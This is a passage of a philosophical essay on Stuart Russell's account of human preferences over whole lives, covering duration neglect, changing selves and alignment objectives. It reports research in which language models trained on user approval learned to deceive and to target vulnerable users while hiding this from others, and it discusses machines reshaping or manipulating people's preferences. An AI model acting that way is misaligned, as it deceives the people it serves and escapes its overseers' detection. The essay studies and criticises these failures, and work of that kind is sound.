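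The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whose work Russell cites, used a different condition. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he compared futures from a single point in time. If two futures begin with the same event, deleting it from both and moving everything else one period earlier must not change your ranking. Harriet's preferences violate this condition. She prefers the second of Russell's sequences, but if both began with an extra moment worth 40, they would have the same maximum and she would be indifferent between them. To get a sum, Koopmans also had to assume independence, roughly that the way you trade today against tomorrow doesn't depend on what comes later.

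The correction helps Russell, because Harriet can have a complete ranking of lives and stick to it without treating a life as the sum of its moments. Additive utility is therefore an extra assumption about what she values, and a designer who builds that assumption into a machine has already settled part of what the machine was supposed to learn from her.

### Mistakes about duration

In his second reply to Kahneman, Russell supposes that Harriet has tasted both Coke and Pepsi and likes Pepsi much better. He thinks it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret meter readings add up in its favour. This is a good argument against overruling a settled taste, but it doesn't show that a robot should repeat the longer cold-water trial, because the students' choice may have rested on a mistake.

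There are several signs that it did. The students tended to say that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and been less cold at its worst. Kahneman and colleagues call these judgements "simply wrong". Six students thought the long trial was the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference in length. The rest knew which was longer but apparently didn't use that knowledge. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". Kahneman and colleagues also doubted that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

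Russell holds that a choice is only evidence of a preference, and that the evidence is poor when the chooser has the facts wrong. Harriet's robot should tell her that the second trial lasted half a minute longer and hurt throughout, and then ask her again. Russell similarly suggests that a tactful robot could alert Harriet to preferences that rest on weak generalisations. If she still wants the long trial, perhaps because she likes to end on an improvement, the meter readings are not a good reason for the robot to refuse.

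Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, asked 325 people which of two painful treatments they would prefer: one lasting an hour that they would remember, or one lasting ten hours that they would completely forget. The remembered hour was preferred by 88 percent when the treatment lay in the future and by 66 percent when it lay in the past. The treatments were hypothetical and the tenfold difference in duration was hard to ignore, but most of these people cared about pain they would not remember.

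Duration seems to matter less when people judge entire lives. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi described a fictional woman called Jen, who was very happy until she died suddenly and painlessly. On average, participants rated her life as equally desirable whether she died at 30 or at 60. When the story added five years that were pleasant but less happy than the rest, participants rated her life as worse. Kahneman recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that he expected this effect to disappear when the same people judged both versions, but it did not.

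Participants who ignored duration had read about only one life. Hardly anyone shown both would be indifferent between 30 happy years and 60, so Russell's films, which always come in pairs, would correct this kind of neglect. The effect of the five extra years is harder to dismiss as a mistake, since people saw both lives and knew how long each lasted. They were wrong to say that Jen had experienced less happiness in total, because pleasant years cannot reduce a total. But in calling her life less desirable, they may have meant that a life should not tail off. Arithmetic cannot refute that value judgement, though Jen herself, at 60, would almost certainly have chosen to live the five years.

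### Whether the films favour memory

Russell's viewer judges the two lives after watching both films, and so has to rely on memory. Russell also describes the viewer as experiencing each life "in a compressed form", which removes much of what the experiencing self would object to, since ten dull years might take up a few minutes.

Kahneman and colleagues describe a small version of this test, in which Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short films without plots, from penguins at play to an amputation. One version of each film was three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings throughout and then judged the whole film. Their peak and final feelings predicted their overall judgements well, and the film's length made no separate difference. A viewer of two entire lives might make the same mistake on a far larger scale.

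The test can be repaired by giving the viewer a record of how long everything lasted and how it felt at the time, and by letting them return to any part of either film before answering. This fits Russell's demand for "sufficient detail and breadth". The answer would then be a considered judgement by someone who knows what the experiencing self went through, rather than a preference for whichever life left the nicer memory. The viewer would still decide how much the felt moments count.

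Russell's remaining reply is that memories are part of life. A wedding day, or an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam, can sustain someone through years of drudgery, so the remembering self may also be judging an experience by its effect on the future. This is true, but a defender of Edgeworth can accept it, because a meter that ran for a whole lifetime would register the pleasure of remembering the wedding as well as the pleasure of the day itself. The reply also doesn't justify the cold-water choice, because none of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile.

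A machine that optimized only for people's memories could harm them. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, considers whether doctors should lengthen painful procedures so that patients will come back. Nobody knows whether lengthening a procedure has this effect on patients who have been told the reason for it. Armitage argues that not telling them fails to respect their autonomy, since most would regard extra pain without immediate medical benefit as important. The same objection would apply to a robot that added a mild ending to Harriet's colonoscopy without telling her, even if she remembered the day more fondly.

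### Preferences about a life as a whole

Derek Parfit's distinction between summative and global theories, in Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows where Russell's definition belongs. Under summative theories, a life goes better the more desires it satisfies, with stronger desires counting for more. Under global theories, the only desires that count are those the person has about their life as a whole, or about some large part of it.

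Parfit imagines that someone offers to make you addicted to a drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and you will always have a supply at hand. Neither the craving nor the injection is pleasant or painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before. A summative theory implies that you should accept, since you will satisfy a strong desire every day. Most people would rather refuse, and on a global theory that preference determines what they should do.

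Russell's ranking of whole lives is a global theory in this sense. A machine that counted satisfied desires would have a reason to give people cravings and then supply the drug. If it followed Harriet's ranking instead, it would have to determine whether she wanted to live like that.

Parfit's other example compares fifty years of love, achievement and great happiness with an endless life that is always just worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. Any undiscounted sum of well-being over time will eventually favour the endless life. Parfit thought that someone could reasonably prefer the fifty years. This is a considered preference, because it depends on knowing how long each life lasts.

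David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the order of events matters too. One person has a deprived childhood and a difficult youth, then succeeds in middle age and retires in peace. Another has a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disaster and a miserable old age. Even if the good and bad moments add up to the same total, most people would choose the life that improves.

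Velleman's next example shows that giving later moments more weight would not save the formula. Two people each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by years of contentment. One divorces, finds happiness with someone else, and regards the first marriage as wasted time. The other stays, and the couple's troubles become the foundation of a better relationship. Both people can have the same feelings at the same times, but only in the second life did the bad years contribute to the later happiness.

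A modeller could still write the value of each life as a sum of rewards by including the person's entire history in the description of every moment. The reward on the last day could then be the value of the whole life. Because this formula would fit any way of valuing a life, it would give no guidance on which one to use.

### What feelings count for on their own

Velleman held that how well someone is doing at a given moment and the story of their whole life are separate parts of their good, and that neither can be reduced to the other. Hedonists go further and hold that only feelings count. They argue that thirty seconds of pain are bad for the person in pain, whatever that person later remembers or prefers, and that a later self who no longer feels the pain is in a poor position to dismiss it. The answers Shardlow and colleagues collected lend this some support, since people gave less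 weight to the length of a painful treatment once it was over.

Kahneman started close to the hedonists. In a 1999 essay, *Objective Happiness*, he proposed measuring happiness by adding up how people feel from moment to moment. By *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he had concluded that people's goals matter too much for this to work. He still called the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. Russell describes him, perhaps approvingly, as being "of two minds", but Kahneman took the definite position that an account of well-being has to consider both selves. In interviews in 2018 he moved further towards the remembering self, saying that people seem to want satisfaction with their lives more than happiness.

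Russell's definition gives feelings considerable weight for most people, because most people want to avoid pain and enjoy their days. It differs from Kahneman's hybrid view in a case like that of a climber who would accept thirty miserable years for one great ascent, and who still says so after watching the film. Russell's machine would help with the climb. A machine built on the hybrid view would also count the thirty years of misery against it, and somebody other than the climber would have to decide how heavily. Giving someone else that decision is a serious drawback of protecting the experiencing self, and it seems justified only where there is reason to think the climber doesn't understand what the thirty years would be like.

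In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin examined an idea similar to Edgeworth's meter but more scientific. If human brains learn partly by reinforcement, as many neuroscientists believe, each person has a reward function that determines which outcomes strengthen behaviour. Designers might align machines with that function instead of with people's stated or inferred preferences. Butlin found some reason to think such machines would help people lead good lives, but also considerable uncertainty, because psychologists have not settled what human reward functions are or how they relate to a person's good.

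Another problem with reward as a target is that a machine that aimed only at the reward signal might stimulate everyone's brains directly. *Human Compatible* cites experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which rats, and later people, could press a button to do this to themselves. Russell instead treats feelings as evidence of preferences. When Harriet gets angry because Alice refuses to do her homework, the robot learns how much Harriet wants Alice to do well at school. Similarly, a wince or a smile can help a machine work out which life Harriet would prefer.

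## Which preferences count when they change or when a choice goes against them

Russell's films show whole lives, but viewers judge them by the preferences they have when they watch. At eighteen, Alice might rank a surgeon's life above every other. At forty, when she is the one working the night shifts, she may care more about her children and her garden. Her new ranking is as much hers as the first. Russell's definition therefore gives each person a series of rankings, one for each time they might watch the films, and a machine has to know which one to follow.

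### Learning what you want and coming to want something else

On pages 241 and 242, Russell distinguishes preference update from preference change. A preference update is learning more about preferences you already have, as when someone tries durian and discovers that they love it. A preference change is acquiring different preferences in some other way. Drugs and brain surgery are his extreme cases, but he also mentions the media, governments, friends and employers. He suggests that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out as genocidal sadists.

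Updates don't threaten the definition, because the ranking stays the same while Harriet and her robot learn more about it. But Russell admits that it can be hard to tell an update from a change. If Alice loves mining after ten years underground, she may have discovered a taste she always had or acquired a new one. Her earlier ranking was a mistake if she always had the taste, but correct at the time if she acquired it.

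Russell sees two problems with genuine changes in preference. One is whether a decision should follow the preferences Harriet has when she makes it or those she will have afterwards. Doctors face this problem because people's wishes about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. Russell asks which preferences doctors should respect if the illness has not damaged the patient's mind, but he leaves the question open.

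In his other example, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors onto the rocks. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release. Most people would side with the earlier Ulysses, but many would side with the later patient, so a rule that always favoured the earlier or the later self would get one of the cases wrong. The difference seems to lie in how the preferences changed, since the patient has learned what the illness is like, whereas the Sirens have bewitched Ulysses.

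Russell's second problem is to explain why anyone would rationally choose to change their preferences. If Harriet prefers A to B, and knows that some experience would make her prefer B, she seems to have good reason to avoid it, because she would then choose something she doesn't want now. This argument is convincing if she can have either and cares only about which she gets. But a ranking of whole lives also covers what she will want during them. If the mine is the only employer in town, Alice could sensibly prefer a life of mining and enjoying it to one of mining and longing for the library. She would then have a good reason to change, but a machine could use the same reasoning to justify making people content with whatever they have.

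### Machines that make people easier to please

A machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences can do so by giving them what they want or by making them want something easier to provide. Russell gives the example of a social-media algorithm that maximises clicks by changing its users' preferences.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect. The experiment shows that training on approval is dangerous, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how far real people's preferences would shift.

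Designers can't solve this by forbidding machines to influence preferences. Russell points out that every experience may change what a person wants, and a useful robot changes its owner's experiences. If the robot does all the cooking, Harriet may lose interest in cooking. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how a person's interests affect what they choose to see, which then affects their interests. The result can be bad even when both the user and the system pursue goals that seem reasonable.

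### Preferences about how preferences change

Russell tentatively suggests, on pages 243 and 244, that machines should learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about the processes that may change their preferences. He refers to processes because people who want a particular change in their preferences often already have the preference they want. If Harriet says she wishes she wanted less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference.

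Russell calls a process preference-neutral if people don't expect it to push their preferences in any particular direction. His examples are travelling widely, joining a lively intellectual community and spending time alone in thought. He compares going through such a process to running an experiment, because you can't predict the result but expect to be better off for having it. Neutrality isn't enough by itself, since hitting yourself on the head could also be neutral, but few people expect it to improve their preferences.

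Russell concedes that people will disagree about which processes are neutral. He mentions the idea of giving every high-school student a few months in at least two other cultures, but parents who hope their children will keep to a strict religious tradition could reasonably expect those months to make that less likely. Russell objects to nudges, which arrange choices so that people tend to pick the better option, because each one depends on a particular idea of a better life. The same objection applies to a list of improving experiences.

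Meta-preferences can also change. Someone whom a machine has drawn into a closed political movement may come to approve of how it recruited them. If the machine follows their new meta-preferences, it can obtain permission for the recruitment after the fact, but if it keeps to the old ones, the person can never learn that their earlier standards were too narrow. Meta-preferences are still useful evidence, especially when someone states them before any pressure begins, as Ulysses did, but they don't settle which self has authority.

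Russell says on page 241 that, for society as a whole, machines should follow the current preferences of current people. In note 47 to chapter 9, he imagines people in 2019 building machines that would still enforce their 2019 preferences in 2099, and compares this to a constitution that forbids amendments. If the people of 2099 want something else "after suitable deliberation", he thinks they should be able to have it, because they and their descendants will live with the consequences.

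This is compatible with the definition if each ranking is tied to the time when the person holds it, as Russell's phrase "who you are now" suggests, but it rules out learning someone's ranking once and following it for sixty years. Even a machine that always follows the latest ranking has to plan ahead, however. If Alice at eighteen would hate to become someone who no longer cares about surgery, the machine has a reason to prevent that now, perhaps by steering her away from people who might give her other interests. At each age, she could then use the machine to restrict how her preferences change later.

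### Weighing earlier and later selves

Richard Pettigrew proposed in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should take their past, present and future selves into account when making decisions. He wrote it after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that his current values might favour staying childless, while his values as a parent might favour having adopted. He therefore treats himself as a collective and bases the decision on a weighted average of all these selves' utilities.

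In the invented example below, each self gives each of three lives a score out of ten. The future self is the person who would exist in the life being rated. The past self always has 10 percent of the weight.

| Life | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with 50% on present, 40% on future | Total with 30% on present, 60% on future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
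| Stay childless | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Stay childless and take a contentment drug | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

If the present gets more weight, the person should stay childless. If the future gets more weight, adopting ranks above staying childless, but the drug ranks above both, even though the past and present selves like it least. The method makes the disagreement explicit and takes later selves' preferences into account, which Russell's definition does not guarantee. It also requires a common scale for different selves' ratings and someone to choose the weights.

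A person can use this method to think through a hard decision. It is riskier as a machine's objective, because giving any weight to future selves rewards the machine for producing selves who give high ratings. Designers could give no weight to a self produced by a drug or a manipulative machine, but they would first have to decide which changes were legitimate.

### Eight objectives for a machine

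Russell and four colleagues at Berkeley examined the problem mathematically. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a machine acts, the world moves from one state to another, and the machine tries to collect as much reward as possible. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgements. An action can now change both the world and θ. The total reward over H steps is

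Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is the machine's action. R_θ is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to the result. Since θ can change, a designer has to decide which version of the person evaluates each step.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but once converted, he rates each further showing at +100. If the machine scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, three showings are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and converting him becomes the best plan. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because Bob's original self would never want this plan and his converted self always would, so no plan is best by the standards of every self Bob could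 become.

They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
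| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve further and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the machine leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, with the machine looking only one step ahead | Makes the machine less capable and still rewards influence that pays immediately |
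| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | Requires a contested choice and can still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the machine could bring about | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Initial reward looks closest to fixing someone's ranking in advance. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, it will keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine that serves Derek's initial preferences encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it, rating each step at −10, but the machine keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

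Changing how far ahead the machine plans does not generally prevent unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for simple cases in which the machine can permanently change a person's reward function. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average reward than the original person ever could, then under real-time reward a machine that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead would take into account that clickbait reduces the user's trust.

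ParetoUD is their most cautious proposal. The machine may follow a plan only if every self it could bring about considers the plan at least as good as the machine doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that no alternative improves on for some selves without being worse for others. This protects Bob from conversion, but requiring every self to agree is too strict in Ulysses's case. His bewitched self would rather reach the Sirens than stay tied to the mast, so he could veto the ropes.

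Mathematics alone can't show whether the machine's influence on Bob's preferences is bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems good. If Bob were a child who hated piano lessons and came to love them, many people would approve of the machine's persistence. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to know what the change was and how it came about.

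The model assumes that the machine knows all of a person's reward functions and how its actions would change them. This makes the negative result stronger, since even perfect knowledge would leave the choice of objective open. But the model cannot directly express meta-preferences, because its reward functions do not evaluate changes between them. A person watching Russell's films could object to a whole life because of how a machine had changed the person living it. This would help in Bob's case, provided the machine consulted him before the conversion. Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person necessarily has a single all-things-considered reward function, or that researchers will ever have access to it.

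They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Later work has looked for conditions under which influencing people's values is acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that changes in people's values should be coherent, grounded in evidence, free from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and should leave people more capable. Bob might endorse his conversion afterwards, but it would not be grounded in evidence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to populations, where the effect of aligning machines closely with current values also depends on how varied people are, how they are connected and how fast their circumstances change.

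### The patient who refuses treatment

A choice can also go against a person's ranking when the ranking hasn't changed. In *Humanity Compatible* (2023), the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright of California Polytechnic State University imagines a patient who refuses a treatment because they fear the pain. The patient needs the treatment and knows it would lead to a better life by their own ranking. Wright argues that Russell's machine might conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate them into it.

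Wright starts from Immanuel Kant's view that people can set their own ends and act for moral reasons, and that others must respect this capacity and never treat it merely as a means. Wright's Kantian machine would assume that the patient wants to be happy and needs the treatment to be happy, but it would not assume that the patient has chosen the treatment. It would first respect the patient's refusal and then help with their fear.

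According to Wright, the economic view of choice can explain the refusal only as a mistake that better information would correct. This is unfair to Russell, who allows that emotion and poor self-control can make people act against their preferences. But his more realistic psychology makes Wright's worry more serious. Russell's machine defers to people because their objections are evidence of what they want. If it is confident that fear caused the refusal, the refusal is weak evidence of the patient's ranking, so the machine has less reason to defer.

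Russell's best reply is that the ranking can include how others treat the patient, just as Harriet's includes climbing Everest by her own efforts. On pages 218 and 219 he adds that her robot might check her equipment and training and stay nearby in case of an accident, but might have to accept her right to take a serious risk of dying. A patient may likewise prefer a shorter life in which doctors respect their decisions to a longer one in which a machine tricks them.

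Whether this protects the patient depends on the utilities they assign to each outcome. Suppose the patient gives a life with freely accepted treatment a utility of 1.0 and a life without treatment 0.4. If persuasion fails, the machine should leave them alone if they give a life with treatment through manipulation 0.2, but should manipulate them if they give it 0.7. Russell says that a person's belief in a moral rule counts in the calculation, but not with infinite weight. Wright wants respect for the patient's will to constrain what the machine may do, whatever the result of the calculation.

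Wright anticipates the reply that the patient may strongly dislike manipulation, and answers that the machine would at best treat them like a child who won't take their medicine. It would help them overcome their fear and accept the treatment without protest, but would value their acceptance only as a means to their overall good. This is a fair description of a machine that seeks acceptance only because it makes treatment easier. It is less convincing if the patient values making the decision for its own sake, since the ranking then includes their agency as part of a good life. But this protects patients only if they have that preference, and those who care little about manipulation would be less protected.

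A related paper by Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, considers Sherlock, an addict who keeps using a drug against his better judgement. They warn that a machine using an economic model might decide that he prefers the drug and help him accept that. Even if the machine knew that Sherlock wished he didn't want the drug, it could remove the conflict by changing that wish. Russell has a good answer, because he doesn't equate preferences with choices. If Sherlock would prefer the sober life after watching films of both lives, the machine should help him quit.

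Sparks and Wright also describe the view that only actual consent can justify coercing Sherlock, not the fact that he would or should have agreed. This is a serious difficulty for any machine that acts on the films, since the person only hypothetically watches them and chooses. Unlike Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him up, Wright's patient has told nobody to override a refusal. A machine can use the ranking to decide which life to recommend to the patient, but the ranking does not give it permission to impose that life.

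### Immediate wishes and reflection in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses similar conflicts without requiring Claude to estimate a ranking of lives. Claude is meant to consider people's immediate requests and the deeper goals behind them, care about their long-term wellbeing, and respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

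The appeal to reflection resembles a modest version of Russell's films and also leaves open which self should do the reflecting. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, the constitution generally favours their autonomy over their welfare. Under the constitution, Claude should also not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude could therefore talk to Wright's patient about the pain and the likely benefits, but should not trick them into treatment, even if they would be grateful afterwards.
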